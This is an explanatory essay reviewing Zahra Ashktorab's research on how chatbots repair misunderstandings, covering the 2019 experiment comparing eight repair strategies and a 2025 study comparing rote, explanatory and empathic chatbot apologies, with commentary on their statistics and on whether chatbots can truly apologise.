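# Zahra Ashktorab's research on chatbot breakdowns and repair

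## How a chatbot misunderstands, and eight ways it can respond

Zahra Ashktorab works in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design systems that suit them. O'Reilly's *Zahra Ashktorab* (2019), a conference speaker page, lists her as a research staff member at IBM's Thomas J. Watson Center with a doctorate from the University of Maryland, College Park. Among other things, she studies what people want from a chatbot that has misunderstood them. She wrote her best-known paper on the subject, *Resilient Chatbots* (Ashktorab, Jain and colleagues, 2019), with three IBM colleagues, Mohit Jain, Q. Vera Liao and Justin Weisz. It sets out eight ways a text chatbot can respond when it has probably failed to understand a request, and reports an experiment on which of them people prefer and why. She has since moved on to large language models, which compose their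 replies afresh. *Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Santillán Cooper, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool she built with other co-authors for judging these models' output, and *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) compares the apologies that chatbots built on them can make.

A breakdown is a point in a conversation where the chatbot fails to understand the user or acts on a wrong understanding. Repair is what either party does to recover and get on with the task. After a breakdown, users may have to try one wording after another until something works, or they may give up on the chatbot or the task. Much of the earlier research on failing robots and software agents had looked at ways to soothe the user, mainly politeness and apology. Ashktorab and colleagues doubted that this would help much when users still couldn't complete their task, so they studied only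 responses that might lead back to it.

### From a sentence to an intent

The chatbots in the 2019 paper reply with prepared responses instead of writing their own. A developer draws up a fixed list of requests the chatbot can handle, called intents, and attaches a response to each. One intent might be "greeting", which both "hello" and "hi" should trigger. Weisz, Jain and colleagues (2019), whose companion project *BigBlueBot* taught people how such chatbots work, point out that users expect chatbots to understand and do far more than they can. The interface contributes to this because an empty text box doesn't show users that the chatbot works from a fixed list.

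The chatbot uses a classifier, a machine-learning program that sorts text into categories, to match the user's sentence to an intent on its list. The classifier gives every intent a confidence score, and the chatbot sends the response for the intent with the highest score. Developers usually add a confidence threshold as a safeguard. If even the highest score falls below the threshold, the chatbot treats the match as a probable misunderstanding.

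In the paper's main example, a bank customer wants to add a daughter to an existing credit card. Suppose the classifier gives 0.46 to "add a credit card", 0.22 to "add an authorized user", 0.15 to "report a lost card" and very little to anything else (these scores are invented for illustration). "Add a credit card" scores highest because the customer's sentence contains the words "add" and "card". It is the wrong match, because the customer already has the card and wants to add a second person to it. If the developer has set the threshold at 0.60, the highest score is too low and the chatbot registers a breakdown.

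The threshold detects misunderstandings only crudely, because a confidence score measures how well a sentence fits the classifier's model of an intent, not whether that is what the user meant. Had "add a credit card" scored 0.80, the chatbot would have given the same wrong answer without detecting a problem. It would also flag a correct interpretation that scored 0.50. Raising the threshold catches more errors but also interrupts more users whom the chatbot had understood. All eight strategies begin only after the chatbot detects a possible misunderstanding, so none of them can help when it is confident and wrong.

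Breakdowns are most common when the user takes the lead and can type or say anything, as with the bank's chatbot here, Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa. A chatbot that asks closed questions ("Which account, savings or current?") keeps the user's replies within what it can process.

### What human conversation suggests

People often misunderstand one another but usually recover within seconds, so Ashktorab and colleagues began with research on how they do it. Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks (1977), in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*, studied a large collection of taped everyday talk. They distinguished the person who starts a repair from the person who completes it. A repair is self-repair if the person who made the troublesome statement completes it, and other-repair if somebody else does. Self-repair was far more common, even when the listener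 had spotted the problem first. Listeners tended to wait until the speaker had finished, often a beat longer, and then did little more than point out the problem by saying "What?" or "Who?", repeating the doubtful word, or offering a guess that began with "You mean". In one recording, a speaker mentions a "waiter", the listener repeats the word as a question, and the speaker changes it to "waitress" and apologizes. The listener then says that this is better, and so evidently knew the right word but let the speaker supply it.

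Schegloff and colleagues called this a preference for self-correction. They used "preference" as a technical term for a pattern in how talk is organised, without claiming to know what the speakers wanted. The 2019 experiment, by contrast, measured preference in the everyday sense by asking people which of two chatbots they liked better.

The psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan offered an explanation for the pattern in *Grounding in Communication* (1991). They treat understanding as joint work, which they call grounding. The speaker needs evidence that the listener has understood, such as a nod, an "uh huh" or a reply that fits, and the two carry on until both believe they have understood each other well enough for their purpose. In their account, people try to keep their combined effort low. Self-repair helps because a listener who makes the correction usually needs extra turns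 to do it, and then has to get the speaker to accept it.

Clark and Brennan list eleven costs that make up this effort, and four of them matter most for a chatbot:

- Formulation cost is the effort of working out what to say, and it rises when the speaker has to find unfamiliar words or start a sentence again.
- Production cost is the effort of getting the words out. Typing costs more than talking.
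- Speaker-change cost is the price of each handover from one party to the other. The 2019 paper speaks of turn-taking cost and counts the turns that a repair may need.
- Fault cost is the price of making a mistake, which includes looking foolish or rude.

People trade these costs against one another. A letter writer can spend time on formulation to avoid faults, while someone on the telephone has to keep talking and correct errors afterwards. The bank's customer has a similar choice between rewording the request, which takes thought and typing, and answering a question from the chatbot, which takes a turn. It is less obvious whether anyone minds being at fault in front of software.

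Misunderstandings are harder to repair when the speaker cannot see how the listener works. A human bank clerk who misheard a customer would share most of the customer's ideas about daughters and credit cards, and a puzzled look would show roughly where the trouble lay. A chatbot's user doesn't know the list of intents or how much weight the classifier gives each word. Ashktorab and colleagues write that, as a result, users may get no sign that a breakdown has happened, and even when they do, they may not know which rewording would help.

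Brennan (1998) had described the same difficulty with older software two decades earlier, in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*. In one case, a student at a library terminal saw a prompt that began with "please" and politely began a search request the same way. The program tried to read "please" as a command and returned an error message. Habits that work on people can even make things worse. When a speech recogniser misrecognises what people say, they often repeat it with exaggerated care, which leads to more errors because the recogniser was trained on ordinary speech.

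Brennan also shows how much the wording of a system's reply matters. Suppose a user tells a spoken email system to read out new messages. If the system answers "What was that again?", the user learns only that it heard something. If it asks whether the user wants to delete the messages, the user learns how it misunderstood and can stop it before it deletes anything. Such questions become tiresome after every command, so Brennan proposed that a system vary how often it asks based on how much damage a misunderstanding would do and how well the conversation has gone so far.

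### The eight strategies

The eight strategies differ in how much the chatbot contributes to the repair. It can say nothing about the misunderstanding or admit it. If it admits it, it can leave the user to reword the request unaided, make the repair itself ("system-repair" in the paper), or show the user what it did or did not understand to help with the next attempt ("assisted self-repair"). In each example below, the bank's customer has asked to add a daughter to a credit card, and the highest-scoring match is "add a credit card", with a score below the threshold.

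#### No sign of a breakdown

With Top response, the chatbot disregards the low score and answers as if the customer had asked to add a new credit card. The customer has to notice that the answer is wrong, work out that the chatbot misread the request, and try again. The advantage is that when the doubtful guess is right, the customer gets an answer at once and never learns that there was any doubt. Ashktorab and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sara Engelhardt and colleagues in which people preferred a robot that carried on despite its uncertainty until they corrected it. In the same experiment, admitting a mistake made the robot seem less likeable and less intelligent.

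#### A sign of a breakdown, but no help with it

In the Repeat strategy, the chatbot tells the customer that it has not understood and repeats its opening prompt. The customer can tell that the request failed but has to reword it without knowing which part caused the problem.

Confirmation corresponds to the human "You mean?". The chatbot states its best guess and asks whether it is correct. In this example, it says the customer seems to want to add a credit card, and the customer says no and rewords the request. Confirmation tells the customer more than Repeat does because it shows how the chatbot misunderstood the request, and the account stays unchanged until the customer answers. However, it adds a turn to the conversation even when the guess is right.

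#### System-repair

Options replaces the single guess with a short list of the intents that scored highest. On the invented scores above, the customer would see "add a credit card", "add an authorized user" and "report a lost card", together with the "none of the above" choice that the paper's version includes. The customer only has to read the list and click, with almost nothing to compose or type. But the list comes from the same ranking that has just put the wrong intent first, so it helps only if the right intent is close behind. If that intent is in ninth place, or the developer never defined it, the customer has read several lines of text and has to start again.

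In Defer, the chatbot hands the conversation to a human agent, and the customer waits for the agent to take over. Ashktorab and colleagues count this as a repair by the system, even though the chatbot stops handling the request, because the chatbot rather than the customer takes the step that is supposed to resolve the breakdown. Defer does not depend on the classifier's ranking, but it does need an available member of staff.

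#### Assisted self-repair

The remaining three strategies are the paper's own designs. Ashktorab and colleagues took the idea from research on explaining machine learning, which commonly highlights the words that most influenced a classifier's decision. A program that files an article under sports might highlight "football". Various methods can extract such words from any text classifier, so the designs do not depend on which classifier the chatbot uses.

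Keyword Highlight immediately answers the request as the chatbot understood it and marks the words in the customer's sentence that led to that interpretation, in this case "add" and "card". The customer can see why the answer is wrong and reword the request, either by removing the misleading words or by using words closer to what they want.

Keyword Confirmation presents the same information as a question. The chatbot leaves the original sentence unchanged and explains in a new message which words it relied on and how it interpreted them. It then asks the customer to confirm before it acts. This reads more like conversation and is safer when the chatbot is about to change something in the account, but like plain Confirmation it adds a turn. If the interpretation is wrong, the customer says no and rewords the request, knowing which words caused the problem.

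Out-of-Vocabulary instead highlights the words that the chatbot did not understand. A developer can find them by checking which words in the customer's sentence are missing from the chatbot's training data or are very unlike anything in it. A bank's chatbot would probably highlight "daughter" if its training sentences never mention family members. The customer then only has to replace that word, which takes less work than composing a new sentence and so has a lower formulation cost.

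It is hard to say how much any of the three explanations would help this customer. In the paper's banking example, the wording that works is "add as authorized user". It still contains "add", one of the two words that caused the misunderstanding, and "authorized user" is a banking term that a parent may never have come across. Highlighting can show the customer which words failed, but not which phrase would work. Apart from the human agent, only Options could show the customer that phrase. In the paper's scripted conversations, however, the customer comes up with it every time, whichever strategy the chatbot has used.

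## What people preferred in the 2019 experiment

Ashktorab and colleagues had the scripted customer find the right words every time, so they could compare how people saw the repairs without differences in how well each one worked. They borrowed the method from *Gracefully Mitigating Breakdowns in Robotic Services* (Lee, Kiesler and colleagues, 2010), which described a robot that brings someone a Sprite instead of a Coke. Depending on the version, the robot apologised, gave the person the drink for free, suggested ways to find the right one or just said "OK", but the outcome was always the same.

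Lee and colleagues asked each participant to rate one such story. Ashktorab and colleagues instead showed people two conversations and asked which they preferred and why, because choosing between two things is simpler than scoring one.

### The design

The researchers wrote 48 conversations, one for each combination of three settings, eight repairs and two outcomes. The user makes the credit-card request in the banking conversations, asks about an earlier order in the shopping ones, and asks for directions to a tourist attraction in the travel ones. Every conversation begins with a breakdown in which the chatbot picks the wrong intent. The chatbot then tries one of the eight repairs, and the user sends a reworded request. The chatbot answers this request correctly in half of the conversations and fails again in the rest.

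The two conversations in a pair always had the same setting and outcome, so they differed only in the repair. They appeared message by message, with three-second pauses to imitate typing. Each participant judged eight pairs and two attention checks. One check repeated an earlier pair to see whether the participant made the same choice. The other compared a chatbot that recovered with one that didn't, and participants passed if they chose the one that recovered.

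Ashktorab and colleagues posted 340 tasks on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and paid $1.50 for about ten minutes' work. They excluded 137 participants (40%) who failed the checks, which left 203 people and 1,624 comparisons. Losses on this scale are not unusual in online studies; Lee and colleagues kept 317 of 457 respondents. But the repeated pair may have excluded some honest participants as well as careless ones. Someone who finds two chatbots about equally good could easily choose differently the second time, and excluding such people makes the remaining preferences look firmer.

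### How choices become a ranking

To turn the choices into a ranking, Ashktorab and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it back to work on chess in 1928 and list later uses that include wine tasting, university rankings and the development of large language models. The model gives each item a positive number, its strength, written π. The probability that people prefer item *i* to item *j* is then

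$$p_{ij} = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

Suppose Options has a strength of 3, Repeat 1.5 and Top response 1 (invented figures). People would choose Options over Repeat with probability 3/4.5, or 67%, which is odds of 2 to 1. They would choose Repeat over Top response with probability 1.5/2.5, or 60%, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Multiplying these odds gives the model's prediction for Options over Top response, which is 3 to 1, or 75%. Choices in two of the pairs therefore help predict choices in the third. This was useful because eight strategies make 28 possible pairs, and the 1,624 comparisons averaged only 58 per pair.

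The strengths are relative, so a high rank for Options doesn't show that anyone enjoyed using it. Cattelan (2012) points out in *Models for Paired Comparison Data* that two people can make exactly the same choices even though one likes all the items and the other dislikes them all.

The standard model also assumes that all the choices are independent, according to the software guide *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025). In this experiment, each person made eight choices. Someone who hates typing might pick Options every time it appears, and those choices are weaker evidence about people in general than the same number from different people. Cattelan considers it more realistic to treat one person's choices as dependent. The package that Ashktorab and colleagues used still couldn't calculate random effects for individual judges in 2025, and their paper describes no other adjustment for this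 dependence, so it probably overstates how certain the differences are.

### Which repairs people chose

Options beat all seven other strategies. Out-of-Vocabulary, which highlights the words the chatbot did not understand, came next and beat Keyword Highlight, Confirmation, Repeat, Top and Defer. No other strategy won a comparison by a margin that met the paper's standard for statistical significance.

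Defer ranked last when the second attempt succeeded and second when it failed. Participants apparently saw no need for a human agent when one rewording was enough, but wanted one after a second failure, even though the agent in the script didn't solve the problem at once. Top and Repeat, by contrast, ranked higher when the second attempt worked. The overall ranking combines the two outcomes, so Defer's place in it partly reflects the decision to make half of the scripts fail. People would have less reason to want a handover if a chatbot usually recovered on the second attempt.

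Participants wrote that they liked Options because it was quick, required little typing and made the chatbot seem more intelligent. It remained popular even in the failed conversations, and one participant said it ended things sooner "instead of stringing me along". Some also valued "none of the above" as a way to tell the chatbot that it had misunderstood. There were also complaints that the list added clutter, took longer to read and felt unnatural.

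Participants who liked Out-of-Vocabulary said it was specific about what had gone wrong and taught them how to phrase requests. Others thought a chatbot looked less competent if it admitted it didn't know a common word. Participants found Keyword Highlight informative, but many disliked how it looked and how wordy it was. The chatbot added an explanatory message every time it highlighted something, and some people mistook the highlighted words for links. Keyword Highlight may therefore have done poorly partly because of this particular design.

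People who chose Confirmation called it polite, because it checked before acting, and more intelligent than Repeat. Those who rejected it didn't want to read and answer another question. Some participants liked how brief Top was, while others found it rude because it started a process they hadn't asked for. Some liked Defer because they expected a person to solve the problem faster, but others objected to the wait.

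### How well the numbers support the conclusions

Ashktorab and colleagues conclude that people generally favoured acknowledgement of the breakdown, explanations and help from the system. The p-values in their table of comparisons support some parts of this conclusion much better than others. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if people had no real preference between the two strategies. Because running many tests produces some low p-values by chance, the paper applies a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual cut-off of 0.05 by the number of tests. The paper divides by eight, which gives 0.00625, but it reports tests of 28 pairs. Dividing by 28 would have been more usual and gives about 0.0018.

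Twelve of the 28 pairs pass the paper's own cut-off. Eleven of them have p-values below 0.001 and would also pass the stricter one. The twelfth, Options against Out-of-Vocabulary, has a p-value of 0.002 after rounding, so it is unclear whether people really preferred Options to the best of the explanations.

The comparisons with Top are the most informative, because it is the only strategy that gives no sign of a breakdown:

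| Strategy compared with Top | What it offers | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Options | A list of likely requests | below 0.001 |
| Out-of-Vocabulary | The words not understood | below 0.001 |
| Keyword Confirmation | The words used, and a question | 0.008 |
| Keyword Highlight | The words used | 0.036 |
| Repeat | Acknowledgement only | 0.315 |
| Defer | A human agent | 0.413 |
| Confirmation | The best guess, and a question | 0.828 |

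Neither Repeat nor Confirmation differed significantly from Top. The data therefore support acknowledging a breakdown and offering help with it, but not acknowledgement alone. The experiment could still have missed a modest benefit from acknowledgement alone. If the choices were independent and spread evenly over the pairs, a true preference of 59 to 41 would pass the paper's significance cut-off only about half the time.

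Most of the evidence for explanations comes from Out-of-Vocabulary. Keyword Highlight did not significantly beat any other strategy and lost clearly to Out-of-Vocabulary. Keyword Confirmation had an advantage over Top that the paper calls marginally significant. Both keyword designs may well be somewhat better than saying nothing, but the experiment doesn't establish this. Out-of-Vocabulary may have done better because it is the only one that points directly to the word the user needs to replace.

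Similarly, the preference for system-repair reflects a preference for Options, because Defer, the only other system-repair strategy, was not preferred overall to any other strategy.

### Who preferred which repair

Ashktorab and colleagues also asked whether preferences varied with the person and the situation. One trait they measured was social orientation, or how much someone enjoys casual, human-like conversation with a chatbot. The idea comes from *What Can You Do* (Liao, Davis and colleagues, 2016), a 17-day field study of an assistant that helped employees find work-related information. According to *All Work and No Play* (Liao, Hussain and colleagues, 2018), people with a low social orientation want something like a search engine and have little patience for long exchanges, while people with a high one want natural conversation and a chatbot with more personality.

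In the 2019 questionnaire, Ashktorab and colleagues measured the trait by asking participants how far they agreed, on a five-point scale, that they like chatting casually with a chatbot and enjoy small talk with one. Answers to the two items were consistent with each other. The researchers also tried to measure attitudes to customer service with two items adapted from Lee and colleagues, one about the importance of efficient service and one about frustration when an agent can't answer at once. Answers to these were so loosely related that the researchers had to analyse each item separately.

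For each of the eight strategies, they then used logistic regression, a method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate what made it more likely to win the comparisons it appeared in. Each analysis used between 356 and 389 comparisons. With 1,624 comparisons in total, the average should be 406, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. A positive coefficient in the table means that the factor raised a strategy's chances of winning.

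| Factor | Strategy | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second attempt succeeded | Repeat | 1.38 | below 0.001 |
| Second attempt succeeded | Defer | −1.37 | below 0.001 |
| Higher social orientation | Top | 0.39 | below 0.001 |
| Second attempt succeeded | Keyword Confirmation | −0.45 | 0.03 |
| More experience with chatbots | Confirmation | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Second attempt succeeded | Top | 0.45 | 0.04 |
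| More frustration with service | Keyword Confirmation | −0.20 | 0.06 |
| Higher social orientation | Keyword Confirmation | −0.18 | 0.07 |
| More experience with technology | Out-of-Vocabulary | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Higher social orientation | Options | −0.22 | 0.08 |
| More frustration with service | Keyword Highlight | 0.19 | 0.10 |

These coefficients are on a logarithmic scale. Raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of a coefficient gives an odds ratio, the number by which the factor multiplies a strategy's odds of winning. The odds ratio for Defer after a success is about 0.25, so if Defer won, say, 60% of its comparisons after a failure, it would win only about 28% after a success. The odds ratio for social orientation and Top is about 1.5, so each extra point on the five-point scale raised the odds of choosing Top by about half.

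The last five effects in the table are only marginal, and the three above them are not much more reliable. Seven factors in eight analyses make 56 tests, and at a cut-off of 0.05, chance alone would produce about three positive results. The paper reports no correction for this, so readers can rely only on the three effects with p-values below 0.001.

Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that sociable users chose Top because they wanted natural conversation and found lists and highlighted keywords mechanical. This fits the earlier work, but participants also described Repeat and Confirmation as natural, and the paper reports no similar effect for either. Sociable users may also have chosen Top because they mind a chatbot's mistakes less.

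### The recommendations

The paper makes four design recommendations, and the scripts limit what the experiment can say about each of them.

A chatbot should be open about misunderstandings without becoming repetitive. Ashktorab and colleagues advise developers to vary the wording of repair messages and to set the confidence threshold so that they don't appear too often, lowering it for people who tolerate Top. They could appear often, since 19% of employees' messages to the human-resources chatbot that Liao and colleagues studied fell below the threshold. But the 2019 experiment can't show where to set the threshold, because the chatbot's first guess was wrong in every script. Participants never saw Top save a turn by acting on an uncertain but correct guess, which probably made it look worse than it is.

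Explanations should look natural and take little effort to use. The chatbot could stop describing its highlighting after the first few times, suggest words to try, or let users edit an earlier message instead of typing a new one. It could also flag a doubtful word before the user sends the message. These ideas address participants' complaints or the effort of repair. However, the scripted user sent the same second message whatever the chatbot had explained, so participants could judge whether an explanation looked helpful, but not whether it would have helped them find better words.

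When the chatbot suggests a repair, users should keep control. "None of the above" lets them reject every suggestion, and they might also want to decide when suggestions appear or remove unlikely ones. The paper's claim that repair works best if the chatbot can suggest the correct action goes further than its evidence. Every repair had the same success rate by design, so the experiment measured only which one people liked. Ashktorab and colleagues acknowledge that users of a less capable chatbot might have to start again several times, which would take more effort than rewording the request themselves. The popularity of Options in the failed scripts is only partly reassuring, because those scripts end after the second failure.

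Finally, chatbots should adapt to the person and the situation. The results give good support for adapting to the outcome, for instance by offering a human agent after a failed repair. The evidence for adapting to individuals is weaker, since social orientation was the only personal trait with a strong effect. Preferences did not differ significantly between banking, shopping and travel, which Ashktorab and colleagues take to mean that their findings may apply more widely. But all three settings involved a single request and answer. In a longer task, such as booking a trip, an early misunderstanding could cause much more trouble.

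The sample was narrow too. Of the 203 participants, 69% were men, about three-quarters had a university degree and 88% were native English speakers. Ashktorab and colleagues found no significant differences by gender, but they could not test how preferences vary across languages and cultures. People who find it harder to rephrase a request in English might value a clickable list even more.

### Why people might let a machine correct them

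In human conversation, people usually correct their own misunderstood statements. The success of Options seems to contradict this. Ashktorab and colleagues explain that people may not mind being at fault in front of a chatbot, so they have less reason to correct themselves. They add that clicking an option saves people the work of rewording and retyping their message.

Participants mentioned less typing and faster progress, which supports the second explanation. None of the reasons the paper lists concern embarrassment or blame, so the first explanation remains a conjecture. A version of Options that made users type out their choice in full would have helped distinguish between the two explanations.

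Ashktorab and colleagues also suggest that people generally like a repair more when the chatbot contributes more to it. Acknowledging the breakdown contributes least, helping the user reword contributes more, and proposing a solution contributes most. The averages for the best strategies fit that order, but acknowledgement alone brought no detectable gain over Top. Defer did poorly overall, even though it relieves the user of the repair.

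The contrast with human conversation may also be smaller than it appears. Options resembles the human "You mean?", except that it offers several guesses at once, and the user still decides which is right. Confirmation is closer to what people do, but its single guess was wrong in every script, so participants never saw it save any work.

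## Later experiments on AI partners and chatbot apologies

Ashktorab later tested more directly whether people judge a machine differently from a person. In 2020 she and her colleagues had 164 people on Mechanical Turk play a cooperative word-association game with incomplete information. People who believed their partner was human found it more likeable, intelligent and creative and felt more rapport with it, although the study found no difference in how often they won or how many turns they took. A 2021 experiment with 199 people varied which AI agent they played with and whether it led or responded, and the bias against AI partners changed with both.

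### When the user has to find the error

In the 2019 experiment, the chatbot used a low confidence score to detect a probable misunderstanding. A chatbot built on a large language model has no list of intents to score. It generates an answer to almost anything, and a wrong answer can be as fluent as a right one, so repair can begin only once the user notices the error and points it out.

The errors also differ from the 2019 breakdowns, in which the chatbot misread the user's sentence and the user reworded it. A chatbot that invents a citation has usually understood the request. When the user objects, the chatbot rather than the user makes the correction, much as speakers correct themselves in conversation when a listener says "What?".

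The correction often comes with an apology. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) collected examples in *Chatbot apologies*. When a user told Microsoft's Copilot that an earlier answer had cost them $130, it apologised and offered to make things right before it had any information about the subject of that answer. When another user asked Google's Gemini why the surgeon in its story was a man, it blamed "a subconscious bias on my part" and historical stereotypes.

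Ashktorab and colleagues left apologies out of their 2019 study because soothing users doesn't help them finish a task. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), the chatbot always corrects its error, and only the apology varies.

### Three errors and three apologies

Ashktorab ran this study with two IBM colleagues and six researchers at the University at Albany, five of them philosophers. They preregistered it, meaning they filed their plan for collecting and analysing the data in advance. This makes it harder to pick an analysis for its attractive result.

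The apologies come from the work of the philosopher Nick Smith, who describes an ideal he calls the categorical apology. Its twelve features include acknowledging the facts, accepting responsibility, naming the moral principle at stake, feeling sorrow or guilt, and committing to reform. A rote apology has almost none of these features; the standard example is the recording that apologises to callers on hold for the delay. An explanatory apology adds an account of how the error happened, and an empathic one focuses on the harm and expresses regret.

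Ashktorab and colleagues wrote one script for each of three errors. In all of them a user called Alice talks to a chatbot:

- It gives a reservation time that looks wrong, and she wonders whether it has mixed up the time zones.
- It suggests nursing or teaching after she says she likes problem-solving and teamwork. She asks whether it would have said the same to a boy.
- It cites an article on mindfulness, and she finds that the article doesn't exist.

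The rote apology is always "I'm sorry", followed by the correction. The other two add a sentence before the same correction:

| Error | Explanatory apology | Empathic apology |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reservation time | "I didn't account for the time zone difference" | "this mix-up might have caused some confusion and inconvenience" |
| Gender-stereotyped career advice | Its "biased assumption" reflects stereotypes in its training data | "making a biased recommendation can limit people's choice in unfair ways" |
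| Invented citation | "I generate responses based on patterns in my training data without realtime verification" | "inaccurate citations can lead to frustrations in research, wasted time" |

Participants saw two apologies at a time, chose one and explained why. Each person compared all three pairs of apologies for each of the three errors, making nine choices in total. The researchers recruited 195 people through Prolific, an online service that finds study participants. They set aside the first 20 as a pilot and excluded 13 more for failed attention checks or poor answers, which left 162. The loss was much smaller than in 2019, and the sample was better balanced, with equal shares of men and women.

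### Which apologies people chose

Ashktorab and colleagues ranked the apologies with the Bradley-Terry model, as in 2019. Explanatory apologies came first overall, empathic ones second and rote ones last, but the order depended on the error. The table gives the apology that was ahead in each comparison and the p-value:

| Error | Explanatory against rote | Empathic against rote | Explanatory against empathic |
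|---|---|---|---|
| All three together | Explanatory, below 0.001 | Empathic, below 0.001 | Explanatory, below 0.001 |
| Wrong reservation time | Explanatory, below 0.001 | Empathic, 0.005 | Explanatory, below 0.001 |
| Career advice | Explanatory, 0.333 | Empathic, below 0.001 | Empathic, 0.001 |
| Invented citation | Explanatory, 0.040 | Empathic, 0.434 | Explanatory, 0.205 |

The paper divides the usual significance cut-off of 0.05 by three, which gives about 0.017. None of the preferences about the invented citation meets this threshold. The table contains twelve tests, and dividing by twelve instead would also narrowly rule out the advantage of empathic over rote apologies for the reservation error.

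The overall ranking is less informative than the rankings for each script because it depends on the mix of errors. Participants preferred the explanatory apology in two of the three scripts, though only weakly in one. If the researchers had replaced the reservation script with another about bias, empathic apologies might have come first. Rote apologies came last in every script, but they were not significantly behind explanatory ones for the career advice and the invented citation.

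The paper reports 1,326 comparisons, but 162 people making nine each should have produced 1,458. It doesn't explain the missing 9%. The missing comparisons are unlikely to account for the differences between errors, since each error lost a similar number. Like the 2019 paper, it describes no adjustment for the fact that comparisons made by the same person aren't independent.

### Explanations and excuses

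Among people who chose an explanatory apology, 51% said they appreciated the explanation. Those who chose an empathic one most often mentioned that it acknowledged the effect of the error (26%) or sounded sincere and warm (25%). Of those who preferred the rote apology, 61% liked that it was short and direct. The most common complaint about both longer apologies was that they included unnecessary information.

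The next most common complaint about explanatory apologies, at 12%, was that they made excuses or shifted blame. According to Ashktorab and colleagues, some participants thought the chatbot was justifying its sexist advice when it cited its training data. Some participants also described the empathic version as too "emotionally woke". Most people explained their choice by praising the apology they picked, so the low percentages for complaints may understate how many people shared them.

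The three explanations also differ in how much they help Alice. The one about time zones confirms what she already suspected and gives her a reason to believe the corrected time. In the one about the citation, the chatbot admits that it doesn't check its answers, then offers her another citation. The replacement is a real article, but anyone who took the explanation seriously would have reason to doubt the new citation. Among participants who rejected an explanation, 7% said it made the chatbot less credible, though the paper doesn't break this figure down by error.

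Ashktorab and colleagues offer another possible explanation for the lack of a clear preference: people rarely meet somebody who fabricates a source and apologises as soon as they are caught, so they have no familiar standard for what such an apology should contain. One participant called it "a bizarre and difficult mistake to make". Either account could be right, and an experiment with several invented citations and differently worded explanations could help decide between them.

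### How serious the errors seemed

Participants also rated the errors on seven-point scales. The researchers measured severity by averaging participants' ratings of whether the mistake would make them angry and whether they would stop using the chatbot. The invented citation scored 3.69, the wrong reservation time 3.43 and the career advice 3.27. All three averages were below the midpoint of the scale and did not differ significantly (p = 0.083).

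People also answered a separate question about whether they would trust the chatbot to answer correctly next time. They were more willing to trust it after the reservation error than after the career advice (p < 0.05) or the invented citation (p = 0.002). Trust did not differ significantly between the career advice and the invented citation. The paper's discussion nevertheless describes the invented citation as the error most likely to make people stop using the chatbot, which goes beyond these results.

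Participants disagreed somewhat about the career advice, which the averages do not show. In their comments, 40% treated it as a minor error and 19% as a major one. One participant thought Alice was "overly sensitive", while another saw "blatant sexism". People who see no offence in the advice may well find any apology for it excessive.

Participants rated the errors, not the apologies, so these ratings are not evidence that an apology restored trust. The correction may matter more than the wording around it. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) found that social chatbots repaired trust better when they corrected their own factual errors than when the correction came from elsewhere. In Ashktorab and colleagues' scripts, the chatbot always corrected itself and Alice always thanked it.

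### Differences between people

People with a higher social orientation, who enjoy casual conversation with chatbots, more often chose empathic apologies (p = 0.002) and less often chose rote ones (p = 0.004). Each extra point on the seven-point social orientation scale raised the odds of choosing the empathic apology by about 15%. People with a stronger wish to understand and control a chatbot's behaviour more often chose explanatory apologies (p = 0.013).

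People who attributed less agency to chatbots, meaning less capacity to think, understand feelings or tell right from wrong, more often chose empathic apologies (p = 0.024). This last result is harder to explain. Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that empathic wording makes up for the capacities these people think chatbots lack. The result could also be due to chance. The paper lists eight personal factors and tests them in three analyses, and about one false positive would be expected in 24 tests. The two results for social orientation are the least likely to be due to chance, and they fit the earlier work on sociable users.

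### What the scripts leave mixed together

The study used only one script per error, so it can't show whether people want empathy after biased advice in general or just preferred that sentence in that conversation about careers. The explanation for the career advice also states the assumption that a woman would be interested in teaching, and a few participants found the apology itself sexist, so another wording might have done better.

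The empathic apologies also begin "I'm so sorry", while the other two types begin "I'm sorry". Some of the empathic apologies' appeal may come from this stronger regret rather than from attention to the effect on Alice. Giving all three types the same opening would have removed this problem.

The experiment also has no condition in which the chatbot corrects the error without apologizing, so it can show which apology people prefer but not whether they want one at all. Ashktorab and colleagues recommend adding such a condition in future work, noting that some participants found the replies too long.

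### Whether a chatbot can apologise

The three philosophers who collected the examples from Copilot and Gemini are also among the co-authors of *Who's Sorry Now*. In their own paper, Magnus and colleagues argue that a chatbot cannot really apologise, however well it chooses its words. Copilot felt nothing when it expressed sympathy for the user who lost $130. They accept that a lack of feeling alone doesn't rule out an apology, since many human apologies fall short of Smith's ideal and are still apologies.

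In their stronger argument, Magnus and colleagues say that a speaker who says "I apologize" performs an act, as an umpire does by calling a play, and needs the right standing and attitudes to perform it. They doubt that chatbots have beliefs or intentions. They acknowledge that other philosophers disagree, but argue that even a chatbot with beliefs about the world would not acquire regret by repeating first-person sentences from its training data.

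They add that accepting an apology makes sense only if the offender can answer for the wrong and credibly promise to change. Many chatbots forget a conversation when the user closes it. If one performs better next time, the improvement doesn't come from a decision it expressed in its apology. Chatbots also tend to apologise whenever somebody complains, whether or not the complaint is justified. The point about memory is the weakest part of the case, because some chatbots can already draw on earlier conversations.

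*Who's Sorry Now* anticipates the objection. The paper describes its subject as either "quasi-apologies" or words that users can easily imagine to be apologies. The words only have to be ones that would count as an apology if a person said them sincerely. The philosopher Fintan Mallory had similarly argued that users engage in a kind of make-believe when they treat a chatbot's output as testimony.

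Magnus and colleagues reject this defence for apologies. They argue that make-believe about statements can be useful, just as talking about "Orion's belt" helps people find certain stars without believing in the hunter. Treating a chatbot's output as testimony can similarly lead users to facts about the world, but pretending that it has apologised leads them only to imaginary facts about the chatbot.

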